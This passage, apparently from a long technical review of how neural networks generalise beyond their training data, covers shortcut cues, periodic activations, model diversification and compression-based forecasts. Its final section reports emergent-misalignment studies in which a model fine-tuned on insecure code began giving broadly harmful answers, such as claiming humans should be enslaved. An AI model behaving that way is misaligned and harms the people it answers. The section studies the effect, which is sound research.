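### Does the same hold under reinforcement learning?

Developers often train language models further with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes text, a reward function scores it, and training changes the weights to raise the score. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) tested the hypothesis in this setting with GPT-2. The model continued the opening of a film review. It received a high reward for positive text if the prompt contained the core cue and for negative text if it did not.

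The table gives the share of contradicting prompts in training at which the model first earned a high reward on such prompts.

| Core cue | Shortcut | Relative extractability | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces | Hyphen at the start | 0.19 | 50% |
| High rating out of ten | The word "review" | 0.57 | 5% |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | "A" at the start | 0.65 | 1% |
| Three other core cues | Various | 1.33 to 5.64 | 0% |

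The order matches the prediction, but the first row is misleading. When half of the prompts contradicted the shortcut, the model's reward on prompts with both cues fell sharply. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to write negative text whatever the prompt. Doing so is correct for three quarters of the training prompts in this case, including every contradicting prompt, so the model may not have learned to count spaces at all.

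Results were also mixed on prompts that had the core cue without the shortcut, a combination that never appeared in training. Training on more contradicting prompts clearly helped only in the task with ratings. This is not very surprising, because two rules fit all the training prompts: "write positive text if the core cue is present" and "write positive text if both cues are present". Contradicting prompts show that the shortcut is not enough by itself, but they don't show that the core cue alone is enough.

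The researchers left out runs that failed on prompts with neither cue, so the results cover only runs in which training otherwise worked. They also tested just one pair of cues at a time.

### One rating for each property

Description length has to be measured separately for each cue and model. Experiments from 2026 tested whether a single number per cue could summarize the outcomes of many contests between cues. They used Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, and covered 37 properties of a text, including its language, its formality and whether it contains lies.

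In one contest, the model learned to separate Spanish computer code from English prose. When it then classified Spanish prose and English code, where the two properties conflict, it went by language. Each of the 663 usable pairs of properties gave two contests, for a total of 1,326. For this pair, the other contest trained the model to separate English code from Spanish prose.

The margin of a contest is the average log-odds in favor of one property on the conflicting texts. The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)), so a probability of 0.95 gives 2.9. Each property has a rating, like a chess player's, fitted so that the difference between two ratings is as close as possible to the margin between those properties. When a pair was left out of the fitting, the ratings still predicted its winner in 92.4% of cases for fine-tuning and 96.5% for probes. The strongest properties included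 language and leetspeak (text with digits in place of some letters), and the weakest included lying, sycophancy and harmful advice.

For probes, there is a simple reason why one number works. Suppose that changing property A shifts the model's average activations by a vector **a**, and changing property B shifts them by **b**. In training the two properties change together, so the classes differ by **a** + **b**, and a simple probe scores each text along that direction. A conflicting text lies at (**a** − **b**)/2 from the midpoint between the classes, so its score is

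(**a** − **b**)·(**a** + **b**)/2 = (|**a**|² − |**b**|²)/2.

The property that shifts the activations further wins. Its rating is half the squared length of its shift, so influence grows with the square of the scale, as it did with the two gauges. In the experiments, the size of the shift closely tracked the ratings for probes. It was less closely related to the ratings for fine-tuning, which changes the activations themselves.

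The ratings have several limits:

- They predict new pairings of properties that have already competed, not the performance of a property that nobody has tested.
- The two methods rank the properties differently, with a rank correlation of only 0.63. A rating from probes is therefore an unreliable guide to fine-tuning.
- Reversing the correlation can change the winner. The formula above gives the same margin either way, and probes mostly behaved accordingly. But when the model was fine-tuned to separate confident, happy texts from hesitant, sad ones, it learned mood. With confident, sad texts against hesitant, happy ones, it learned confidence.
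- When two properties had similar ratings, about 40% of fine-tuning runs learned neither and gave nearly every text the same label.

The experiments themselves may also be unreliable, because AI systems ran most of them and language models wrote and checked most of the passages. The human author thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but gives the overall story about an 80% chance of being right. The author worries most about how the passages were produced.

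### Telling the model which cue to use

The same project tested whether an instruction could change which property wins. The prompt named the intended property, for example by asking the model to classify a passage by how many specific figures it contains and ignore everything else. With fine-tuning, this moved the result towards the named property in most cases, including most of those where that property had been losing. Some of the strongest properties became weaker when named. In a model with 27 billion parameters, naming worked even for lying, one of the weakest properties.

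Naming hardly affected probes that averaged the activations over the passage, even though the instruction came before the passage and could have influenced how the model represented it. The instruction apparently changed which information the model used to answer much more than it changed how the model represented the passage.

Changing the examples worked less reliably for the weakest properties. The project added one of the two conflicting combinations to the training data, labeled by the weaker property, and tested the model on the other conflicting combination. This succeeded in 69% of cases but consistently failed when the gap between the ratings exceeded about 12.7. As in the reinforcement-learning experiment, the labels of three combinations do not determine the label of the fourth.

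### From orbits to forces

Pre-training could in principle let a network extract a deeper kind of cue, the mechanism that produced the data. Kepler described the shapes of planetary orbits, and Newton later explained them with a law of force that also applied to other problems. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a transformer trained only to predict orbits would apply Newton's mechanics to new tasks.

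Researchers pre-trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999. The researchers then applied what they call an inductive bias probe, which, unlike the probes described so far, fine-tunes the model and examines only its outputs.

The test starts from a theory about which underlying state matters, here the planets' relative positions, velocities and masses. The researchers made 100 small data sets in which the output depended only on this state, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each. If the model's bias matches the theory, each copy should give nearly the same output for two inputs with nearly the same state. Instead, such inputs often received different outputs, and inputs with very different states received similar ones. The new inputs have no single correct answer, so the test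 measures which distinctions the model makes when it extrapolates, not its accuracy.

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the model to predict the strength of the gravitational force, which is proportional to m₁m₂/r² for masses m₁ and m₂ at distance r. They searched for a formula that matched its predictions on each of five samples of solar systems, but the search never found the correct law. One result was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law every time from the predictions of a simple nearest-neighbor method that was given the true state.

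All five samples were random draws from the same test set, and one fine-tuned model made all the predictions. The differences between the formulas therefore show that no simple formula fits the predictions well. They don't support the paper's conclusion that the transformer behaves as if it builds a different law for each sample.

### Does fine-tuning hide what the model learned?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) object in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that fine-tuning can destroy the knowledge it is supposed to reveal. They repeated the orbit experiment, using a linear probe on the frozen model instead of fine-tuning it. On unfamiliar systems, the probe's estimates followed the inverse-square law with a correlation above 0.90, compared with about 0.05 after fine-tuning. In their analysis, the fine-tuned model discarded quantities that change during an orbit, such as distance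 and speed, and relied on constants such as mass.

This result raises the same puzzle for physics that BERT raised for grammar, since a probe can decode the core cue but the fine-tuned model does not use it. Internò and colleagues are right that failure after fine-tuning doesn't show that the information was missing. But how the model will extrapolate from a few new examples also depends on what fine-tuning does.

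The original model may also have represented positions poorly. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own random starting vector, so the model had to learn which bins were neighbors. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) found that a linear readout of the learned vectors recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86. Liu and colleagues examined only these input vectors, so later layers may have represented positions better. In their own transformers, which received coordinates as ordinary numbers, forces were almost perfectly decodable (R² of 0.999) when the model could see only the last two positions. With 100 positions, the R² fell to about 0.9, and the shape of the ellipse became almost perfectly decodable instead. They did not fine-tune these transformers on new tasks, so it is unknown whether the models would use the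 forces there.

### What next-move prediction makes extractable

An experiment with the board game Othello gives a clearer idea of what pre-training does encourage. Vafa and colleagues pre-trained a transformer to predict the next move from the earlier moves, and its top choice was legal 99.9% of the time. They then fine-tuned copies of it on small data sets that gave each board position a random label of 0 or 1. One score measured whether the copies gave the same answer to different move lists that lead to the same board, and another whether they gave different answers to different boards. On both scores, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

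The pre-trained transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike, about the same as a transformer without pre-training (0.71). For telling different boards apart, it scored 0.62, compared with 0.84 without pre-training. It separated boards less well when they allowed the same legal moves (0.46) than when they allowed different ones (0.63). Predicting legal moves does not require telling apart boards that allow the same ones, so pre-training put little pressure on the model to make their differences easy to extract. This explains little of the low overall score, however, since the score was almost as low for boards with different legal moves.

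Pre-training still helped with new tasks that depend on the board. In judging which color had more pieces, the transformer was 95.6% accurate with pre-training and 75.4% without it. In judging whether black had more pieces in the top or bottom half, it was 96.5% accurate with pre-training and 85.5% without it. A model can therefore learn much that helps it answer particular questions about the board without having a general bias towards the board's true state.

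## Does changing the bias change the extrapolation?

Pre-training changes a network's bias by giving it more data, so the effects of the bias are hard to separate from those of the extra data. A cleaner test keeps the training data fixed and changes only the bias. If the network still fits those data but its predictions elsewhere change, the change in bias is responsible. Xu and colleagues did this by matching activation functions to known target functions. Others have tried it when they knew less about the target.

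### An activation function that repeats

Since ReLU networks end in a straight line and tanh networks level off, neither can continue a cycle indefinitely. Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020), in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, proposed an activation function called Snake:

x + sin²(ax)/a.

Its graph is a rising line with a ripple that repeats every π/a, and its slope, 1 + sin(2ax), is never negative. A plain sine unit rises and falls, which gives the loss many local minima, where any small change to the weights makes the fit worse.

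A single Snake unit grows without limit, but two units can cancel each other's growth. With input weights of 1 and −1, they add up to

[x + sin²(ax)/a] + [−x + sin²(ax)/a] = (1 − cos(2ax))/a,

a pure wave that never stops. Other weights give waves of other frequencies, and enough waves add up to almost any periodic function. Ziyin and colleagues prove that a wide enough Snake network can approximate any well-behaved periodic function along the whole number line. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them.

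ReLU, tanh and Snake networks trained on a sine wave all fit the training points. Only the Snake network continued the wave at the right frequency, though its amplitude was slightly off. Replacing ReLU with Snake in a standard convolutional network left accuracy about the same on CIFAR-10, an image classification task that doesn't involve cycles.

The tests on real data are weaker evidence about extrapolation, because the ReLU networks also fit the training data worse. One test trained networks on the value of the US stock market up to January 2020. Over the next four months, Snake had a mean squared error of 0.0089, against 0.0113 for ReLU, and it was the only method that predicted a decline. But a bias towards cycles can lead a network to predict a downturn whether or not one is coming. Snake also forecast a recession lasting until early 2022, but the market climbed to new records in 2020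 and 2021.

### When nobody knows the period

Snake also needs a suitable value of a. Ziyin and colleagues use 0.5 by default but recommend 5 to 50 for periodic data. On the target sin(x) + sin(4x)/4, a network with a = 1 treated the faster wave as noise, while one with a = 16 seemed to learn both waves.

Belcak and Wattenhofer (2022), in *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks*, tested how networks extrapolate periodic signals when the period is unknown. They trained the networks on five periods on each side of zero and tested them on the next five in each direction. The signals had no noise and stayed between −1 and 1.

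| Method | Mean squared error outside the window |
|---|---|
| Sine units | 0.209 |
| Snake, a fixed | 0.375 |
| Snake, a adjusted by training | 0.391 |
| Recurrent network (GRU) | 0.071 |
| Search over many guesses at the period | 0.046 |

Letting training adjust the frequency did not help. In a simpler test, a single Snake unit had to learn the output of another Snake unit with a = 1. Training started with a between 0.7 and 1.3, and only a minority of runs reached a = 1.

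A short calculation suggests why. Suppose we fit sin(ωx) to sin(x) over ten periods, from −10π to 10π. The mean squared error is approximately

1 − sin(u)/u, where u = 10π(ω − 1).

This falls steadily towards zero only if u starts between about −4.5 and 4.5, so ω must start within 14% of the right frequency. From further away, gradient descent gets stuck in a local minimum. Doubling the window reduces the 14% to 7%. A wider window therefore determines the frequency more precisely but makes it harder for gradient descent to find.

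The search in the last row avoids this problem by training many small ReLU networks, each with its own candidate period. The input x is transformed, as it was with the sine and cosine pair earlier, but here each network receives the remainder of x after division by its candidate period. The search keeps the candidates that work best on held-out data from inside the window and generates new ones from them. The initial candidates came from the same range from which Belcak and Wattenhofer had drawn the true periods, which made the search easier.

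### Learning the activation function

An engineer who doesn't know a task's structure can have a computer search for a suitable activation function. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) represent the function as about 50 points joined by straight lines. An inner loop trains a network with the function fixed, then an outer loop adjusts the heights of the points to reduce the network's error on validation data. The process repeats with new initial weights and a new split of the data. The resulting function is then kept fixed and can replace ReLU in new networks.

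ReLU networks tend to fit their data with simple functions that vary slowly. On image classification this preference was close to ideal. Learned activations improved accuracy only slightly, and a search that started from ReLU ended near GELU. But learned activations clearly helped when the networks had to output a digit's value as a number, instead of choosing among ten classes, with the same images. On 16 collections of tabular data, ordinary ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, and learned activations closed the gap. These tests all used new examples from the training distribution, so they show that the bias affects generalization but provide little evidence about extrapolation.

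Arithmetic tasks come closer to testing extrapolation, because the test pairs of numbers never appear in training. On addition modulo 27, networks with a learned activation reached high test accuracy about ten times sooner than ReLU networks. The researchers compared activations on 22 such tasks, scoring each by its speed or accuracy as a share of the best result on that task. ReLU averaged 19.9%. Activations learned on a single task averaged 54.0% across all 22, and one learned on all the tasks together reached 61.5%.

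The clearest evidence about extrapolation comes from a ten-class version of the earlier images, in which a digit and a photograph both indicated the class. ReLU networks again used only the digit, so their accuracy was at chance (10%) when only the photograph matched the label. Changing just the activation function could make a network rely more on either the digit or the photograph. Both matched the label in the training images, so the information about which to use came from the validation images, where only one matched. With enough further training, networks still came to rely mainly on the digit.

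### Training models to disagree

Engineers can also train several models that fit the same data in different ways and choose among them later. In *Agree to Disagree*, Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) train a first model as usual, then train a second on the same examples plus some unlabeled inputs from another distribution. With two classes, the second model minimizes

training loss + α × average of −ln(p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂).

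Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' probabilities for the first class on an unlabeled input, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The sum inside the logarithm is the probability that the models would disagree if their answers were sampled independently from these probabilities. If p₁ is 0.9, the penalty is 1.71 when p₂ is also 0.9 and 0.20 when p₂ is 0.1.

Suppose the training photographs show camels in deserts and cows in meadows, and the first model has learned to classify by background. The unlabeled photographs show camels in meadows and cows in deserts. The first model labels a camel in a meadow a cow, so the second must label it a camel. For the same reason, the second must label a cow in a desert a cow. These two cases and the training labels cover all four combinations of animal and background, so the second model classifies by the animal. Pagliardini and colleagues prove a version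 of this result for two cues that each take two values.

They call the method D-BAT. The table gives test accuracy with ordinary training and then for the better of the two D-BAT models.

| Training data | Unlabeled inputs from the test distribution | Unlabeled inputs from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Digits whose color matches the label | 12.3% → 90.2% | 27.1% → 90.1% |
| Digits joined to clothing | 52.9% → 94.8% | 52.9% → 89.0% |
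| Digits joined to vehicles | 50.0% → 73.3% | 50.0% → 58.0% |
| Birds on land or water backgrounds | 86.0% → 88.7% | not tested |
| Everyday objects in several visual styles | 50.4% → 51.1% | 51.7% → 51.7% |
| Tissue slides from several hospitals | 80.3% → 93.1% | 80.3% → 88.8% |

The gains were largest where a shortcut matched the label perfectly in training. In a separate test on five classes of CIFAR-10, training models to disagree lowered in-distribution accuracy only slightly, from 92% for sets of ordinary models to 91.2% for sets of D-BAT models.

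The second model can also satisfy the objective without learning a new cue. If the unlabeled inputs are easy to distinguish from the training inputs, it can use the first model's cue on the training inputs and reverse that model's answers on the unlabeled ones. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that a badly chosen unlabeled set can introduce a new shortcut.

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, train a network with shared inner layers and two output layers, or heads, whose predictions should be independent rather than opposite. On unlabeled inputs, the loss penalizes the mutual information between the heads' predictions, which measures how much one prediction reveals about the other. A head that always gives the opposite answer reveals as much as an exact copy, so the loss penalizes both equally. In the paper's hardest bird test, the background always matched the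 bird in training. The chosen head was 82.4% accurate on the worst combination of bird and background, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary pair of models.

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) show in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* that opposition works best when the shortcut is always wrong on the unlabeled inputs, and independence works best when the shortcut is right half the time. On images of digits joined to vehicles, moving away from the best mixture of unlabeled data lowered accuracy by up to 30 points.

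### Making models use different parts of the input

Models can also differ in which parts of an input affect their output. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) compares models' input gradients, which measure how much the output changes when each pixel changes slightly. For each pair of models, the loss includes the squared cosine of the angle between their gradients on every training image. The squared cosine is 1 when the gradients are parallel and 0 when they are perpendicular.

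Used alone, this penalty produced models that each relied on one or a few pixels. The researchers therefore added another penalty to keep the gradients close to directions in which natural images vary, which they estimated from unlabeled images. They tested the method on images made of four tiles. All four tiles matched the label in training, but only one did in each of the four test sets.

| Method | Best model's accuracy, averaged over the four test sets |
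|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.5% |
| Perpendicular gradients, 8 models | 63.0% |
| Perpendicular gradients, 1,024 models | 71.9% |
| Both penalties, 8 models | 76.2% |
| Both penalties, then retraining and combining models | 85.4% |
| Training on data where only the relevant tile matches | 85.5% |

More than one pair of models can fit the data with perpendicular gradients. In the two-gauge model, the gradient consists of the two weights. The weights (1/3, 0) and (0, 1) fit the data, are perpendicular and use one gauge each. But (0.4, −0.2) and (0.2, 0.4), which use both gauges, also fit the data and are perpendicular. On the conflicting input (−3, 1), they output −1.4 and −0.2, while the single-gauge models output −1 and +1. The starting weights and the optimizer determine which pair of models training finds.

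### Choosing from the set

Since in-distribution accuracy can't identify the right model, Lee and colleagues request labels for the unlabeled inputs on which the heads disagree most. They usually use 16 labels, but one was enough for the digits and vehicles. On the hardest bird test, their method with four labels did better than two fine-tuning methods that used 128.

A single model's uncertainty is a poor guide to which inputs need labels. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) explains that a model that has learned a shortcut can be confidently wrong over a large region, so a method that requests labels only where confidence is low will miss that region.

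A person can also choose a head without new labels by checking which part of an image each head uses. When each image joins a digit to a vehicle, one training image is enough to show that one head uses the digit and the other uses the vehicle. But the person must already know that the vehicle matters.

The best of the models from *Predicting is not Understanding* was 82.5% accurate on tissue slides from a new hospital, compared with 68.4% for ordinary training. Getting that accuracy depends on picking the best model, and the best one for one new hospital was typically not the best for another. Labels for 1% of the new hospital's images, fewer than 1,000, would have been enough to rank the models almost perfectly.

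### Where the new bias fits

Adding more models to a set does not remove the need for a suitable bias. Suppose two unlabeled photographs both show camels, and three models label them "camel, cow", "cow, camel" and "cow, cow". Any two models disagree on at least one photograph, but none labels both correctly. Benoit and colleagues prove that much larger sets can fail in the same way. In their experiments, using more than two models did not meaningfully improve the results.

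They also showed that the best architecture depends on the unlabeled data. They kept the training images fixed and applied D-BAT to a fully connected network and a convolutional one. With one unlabeled set, the fully connected network was 89.2% accurate and the convolutional one 56.7%. With another set, the scores were 55.4% and 77.0%. Each architecture did well when the unlabeled images contradicted the shortcut it tended to learn.

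Every intervention here replaces one assumption with another and helps only where the new assumption fits the task. For example, Snake assumes that the target repeats, while D-BAT assumes that the first model's cue fails on the unlabeled inputs.

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, found the same dependence in small language models, although they tested the models only on new text of the kind used in training. They learned activation functions on one kind of text, then used them in new models trained on the same kind or another. When the two kinds matched, the learned functions improved performance on all seven data sets. Functions learned on mathematics did worse than standard ones on ordinary language and code.

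## Can theory say in advance which generalization a network will adopt?

Once researchers have seen how a network generalizes, they can usually find a reason for it. They can say it followed the shortcut because the shortcut was simple, or the core cue because the data made that cue worth learning. To make a fair forecast, they have to list the candidate generalizations beforehand and predict which one the network will adopt, using a quantity measured without looking at its behavior on the new inputs. The result must also be able to contradict the prediction. By this standard, the lowest-degree account of parity began as an explanation of a known failure, not a forecast.

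### Counting bits

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a fair forecast of which generalization a network will adopt. Its theory treats a network as if it minimized the length of a message that transmits the training labels. The message first describes a model, then gives the labels in a code based on the model's predictions, as when probes are used to measure description length. A more detailed model takes longer to describe but can shorten the code for each label.

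For N training examples, the expected total is

L + N × (H + D).

Here L is the number of bits needed to describe the model, H is the average number of bits needed to encode each label using the true probabilities, and D is the average number of extra bits needed per label because the model's probabilities differ from the true ones. H is the same for every model, so the learner minimizes L + N × D.

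Suppose the candidates are a shortcut model and a core model. Their totals are equal when

L_short + N × D_short = L_core + N × D_core,

and solving for N gives the training-set size at which the preference switches:

N* = (L_core − L_short) / (D_short − D_core).

Suppose the core model takes 2,000 bits to describe and wastes 0.05 bits per label, while the shortcut takes 200 bits and wastes 0.5 bits per label. Then N* = 1,800 / 0.45 = 4,000 labels.

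| Training examples | Total for the shortcut | Total for the core cue |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 700 bits | 2,050 bits |
| 4,000 | 2,200 bits | 2,200 bits |
| 10,000 | 5,200 bits | 2,500 bits |

When the inputs fully determine the labels, a shortcut that wastes 0.5 bits per example is right about 89% of the time. If it were right 95% of the time, it would waste only 0.29 bits per example, and the switch would come at about 7,600 examples. Marty and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, that pre-training lowers the description length of complex models. If it reduced the core model's description length to 650 bits, the original switch would come at 1,000 examples instead of 4,000.

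### Reading model bits from a learning curve

Nobody can read L directly from a network's weights, so Marty and colleagues estimate it from how quickly the network learns. For each cue, they make a data set in which they shuffle everything else, so that only that cue helps with prediction. They then apply the coding method that Voita and Titov used for probes, training new networks on larger and larger portions of the data. From the total code length, they subtract the bits that the final network would still need to encode the data. The remainder is their estimate of L, and it equals the area between the learning curve and its final level.

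In the earlier example with 1,000 labels, the easy cue took 131 bits and the hard one 412. If the final probes assign the same probabilities as the last probes did, 0.99 for the easy cue and 0.90 for the hard one, they would encode all the labels in 15 and 152 bits. Subtracting these from the totals leaves about 116 bits for the easy model and 260 for the hard one.

To estimate the description length of the labels, the researchers test each single-cue network on held-out data from the training distribution. Neither measurement shows which cue a network uses when both are available. The theory also covers partly learned versions of each cue, which have shorter descriptions but predict less accurately.

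### Two tests with colored digits

The networks had two hidden layers of 256 units and were trained to classify handwritten digits by whether they were at least 5. In the first test, the digit always determined the label, and its color matched the label 75% of the time. Networks trained on few examples relied on color, and those trained on more relied on the digit's shape. The switch came at about the predicted training-set size.

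In the second test, the researchers flipped 15% of the labels, so the digit predicted the label only 85% of the time. The images also came from two sources with opposite color codes, which made color useless by itself. But the last column of pixels in each image held one of 100 watermarks, 50 for each source. A network that memorizes all the watermarks can identify each image's source and then use the color to predict its label, even if the label was flipped.

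Here the networks relied on the digit most at intermediate training-set sizes, then switched to the watermarks as the data grew. The switch made them less robust, because the memorized patterns would be useless on images from a third source, where the digit would still work. The theory predicts the switch because the watermark model takes many bits to describe but uses the fewest extra bits per label. When a data set contains both a simple shortcut and a complex one, networks may rely on the core cue only within a limited range of training-set sizes.

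Marty and colleagues then varied the reliability of the cues and the number of watermarks. Making color less reliable led to an earlier switch to the digit, and adding watermarks delayed the switch away from the digit. Across all configurations, the predicted and observed switching points were close to equal, with a correlation of 0.976. This is a more demanding test than ranking pairs of cues by extractability, because the theory has to predict the number of examples at which each switch happens.

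The experiment meets the conditions for a fair forecast, although the paper reports predictions and results together. But its scope is narrow. The researchers supplied the candidates by hand, and they could isolate each cue only because they had created the images. The theory also assumes that a network uses one cue or the other, while real networks shifted gradually and used both near the switch. Each point on a learning curve requires training a network from scratch, which is why the tests used small networks.

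Measuring the bias itself would be one way to avoid supplying candidates. In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) infer a hidden penalty on the weights from how training departs from the gradient of the loss. Someone would still have to work out what that penalty implies for new inputs.

### Which grammar explains the sentences best?

A similar trade-off between simplicity and fit may explain which rule of grammar a transformer learns. In the question-formation task, the outcome depended on the random seed and the training sentences. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) found in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* that it also depends on what the network is trained to predict. They compared five training objectives on five tasks of this kind. Transformers consistently favored the grammatical rule only when they were trained to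 predict every word of the sequence. Those trained to predict only the answer, or part of it, often failed to learn it.

Ahuja and colleagues argue that a grammar of nested phrases can be the simpler way to account for whole sentences, even though moving the first auxiliary verb looks simpler than finding the main clause's auxiliary. A grammar of nested phrases can reuse the same few rules in many kinds of sentence, while a grammar that works from left to right needs separate rules for many of them.

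They tested the idea on subject–verb agreement. After "my zebra by the yaks", the grammatical rule gives "swims", because the subject is the zebra. The word-order rule gives "swim", because the nearest noun is plural. The training sentences fit both rules. The researchers wrote grammars by hand and compared their posterior probabilities, which satisfy

P(grammar | data) ∝ P(grammar) × P(data | grammar).

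The first factor, the prior, is smaller for grammars with more symbols and rules. The second measures how well the grammar fits the data. The table gives the natural logarithm of each factor, so the two are added, and the grammar with the total closest to zero is the most probable. A sentence type is a sequence of word categories, such as determiner, singular noun, verb.

| Grammar | 120 sentence types (prior, fit, total) | 12 sentence types (prior, fit, total) |
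|---|---|---|
| Nested phrases (grammatical rule) | −367, −639, −1,006 | −169, −34, −203 |
| Left to right (word-order rule) | −619, −616, −1,235 | −190, −30, −220 |
| List of memorized sentence types | −4,567, −574, −5,141 | −281, −30, −311 |
| Any category may follow any other | −58, −2,297, −2,355 | −51, −121, −172 |

The memorized list fits best because it gives each of the 120 types a probability of 1/120, for a log-likelihood of 120 × ln(1/120), or about −574. But it needs a separate rule for every type, so its prior probability is tiny. The nested grammar has the best total of log prior and log-likelihood for 120 types, and transformers trained on such sentences almost always chose the verb that fits the grammatical rule. With only 12 types, the loosest grammar has the best total. Transformers trained on those sentences chose the verb that fits the grammatical rule about half the time,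 so they preferred neither rule.

The 12-type result supports the account less than it first appears to. When only the two rules are compared, the nested grammar still scores better by 17 units, so the account would predict the grammatical rule. The account matches the result only because the comparison also includes a grammar that ignores agreement altogether. A learner using that grammar would ignore the subject in familiar sentences too, so chance performance on new sentences fits it only loosely.

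The theory explains the 120-type result only after the fact, because earlier work had already shown that transformers can learn the grammatical rule. The 12-type case is closer to a test because it could have turned out differently. The main comparisons held for 49 settings of the prior, but two data sets are very few for testing a theory, and Ahuja and colleagues claim only a correlation.

They also found that one network can contain both rules. They took a partly trained question-formation model that scored 30% on sentences where the rules differ and searched for attention heads to switch off. With one set of heads left on, the model scored 100% on those sentences, and with another it scored 0%. The same search found neither rule in untrained networks. They could still find both sets for most of the rest of training, so the network's behavior depended on the balance between them.

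### Sudden changes during pre-training

The way a large language model generalizes can reverse while its loss hardly changes. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested checkpoints (saved copies from different points in training) of OLMo3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. One test prompt contains 32 solved arithmetic problems whose answers run from 1 to 32 in order, so a model could match every example either by doing the arithmetic or by counting up. The answer to the next problem breaks the sequence. If it is 68 − 62, a model that does the arithmetic answers 6, while one that continues the count answers 33.

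| Pre-training tokens (pieces of text) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2.17 trillion | 81% |
| 2.19 trillion | 0% |
| 2.21 trillion | 81.7% |

Other tests showed similar jumps. In one, the model had to identify a historical figure from scattered facts and then answer further questions about that person. Its accuracy swung between 20% and 95% at neighboring checkpoints.

Wen and colleagues examined several simple explanations:

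- General noise in the scores is unlikely, because results on ten ordinary data sets stayed steady.
- The strict scoring of answers as right or wrong is not responsible, because the probabilities of the answers jumped too.
- A single further training step barely changed the results, even with a large learning rate.
- Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them.

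The third check is weaker than the others. The checkpoints in the table are about 20 billion tokens apart, so a stable single step does not rule out slower oscillations.

The researchers' own explanation is that general and superficial procedures compete for the model's limited capacity, and the data in each stretch of training determine which kind prevails. But they studied a phase in which the data were randomly shuffled, so long stretches should be very similar. Such small differences could change the outcome only if the two kinds of procedure were almost evenly matched.

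This explanation was developed after the jumps were observed, but one experiment tested part of it. Wen and colleagues selected data that had encouraged either arithmetic or counting in the original run, then continued training a checkpoint on each selection. The model's behavior became more stable and moved in the intended direction. The prediction relied on outcomes from the original run and was tested only once, on one checkpoint. It also doesn't explain what in the data causes the change.

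The jumps are hard to reconcile with a simple reading of the bit-counting theory. Each candidate's total is a straight line in N, and two straight lines cross at most once, so a network should never return to a candidate it has abandoned. But OLMo3-32B lost the arithmetic rule and regained it. This doesn't refute Marty and colleagues' theory, which concerns networks trained to convergence on data sets of different sizes, not one long training run. It does show that we can't predict what a particular checkpoint will do from the amount of training data alone.

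### Why narrow fine-tuning can spread

Some of the most surprising generalizations appear when developers fine-tune a model on bad behavior in one area. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes a model fine-tuned to write insecure code. The model also began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, including claims that humans should be enslaved. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues describe it as unexpected, so they had not forecast it.

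At least two solutions fit the training data: a narrow one, in which the model behaves badly only when it writes code, and a general one, in which it behaves badly everywhere. A theory would have to explain why training favors the general solution.

A theory could start by comparing how well the broad and narrow solutions fit the training data. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that models with lower training loss usually gave more harmful answers outside the training topic. They also fine-tuned one model on risky financial advice under 29 learning-rate schedules, which vary the size of the training steps over time. No schedule clearly gave better behavior on other topics at a similar or lower training loss. This suggests that ordinary training does not easily find a narrow solution that fits as well, but it does not rule one out, because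 none of the schedules rewarded narrowness.

Two other quantities that might decide which generalization a network adopts are the size of its weights and the flatness of the loss, meaning how little the loss rises when the weights change slightly. *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026) separates the two on small arithmetic tasks, where a network can either memorize the examples or learn the rule. It constructs solutions of both kinds with exactly the same flatness. With enough training examples, the general solution has smaller weights, because it reuses the same features while the memorizing one needs units for particular examples. A training method that favors only flat solutions produced very flat networks that still memorized, while weight decay led networks to learn the rule. Flatness alone therefore isn't enough to produce the general solution. Experiments on arithmetic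 tasks can't show whether weight size explains emergent misalignment.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for flat directions in the loss of a language model with 14 billion parameters. Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf compared the model's activations under prompts that described the same speaker as reckless or as careful. The differences were similar across four topics, including code and medicine. If the loss were unusually flat along the related directions in the weights, training could move along them without raising the loss much. Instead, the loss was about seven times as sharply curved along them as along random directions.

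Nadaf also removed the shared activation directions throughout a fine-tuning run. This blocked the general solution, reducing misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, but the model no longer learned the narrow bad behavior either.

The order in which the behaviors appear seems to support a different conclusion. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and compared them with copies fine-tuned on secure code. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became more misaligned with both random seeds. Where misalignment did appear, it came late. On average, the model had already learned 93% of the coding task at the last checkpoint before misalignment increased significantly.

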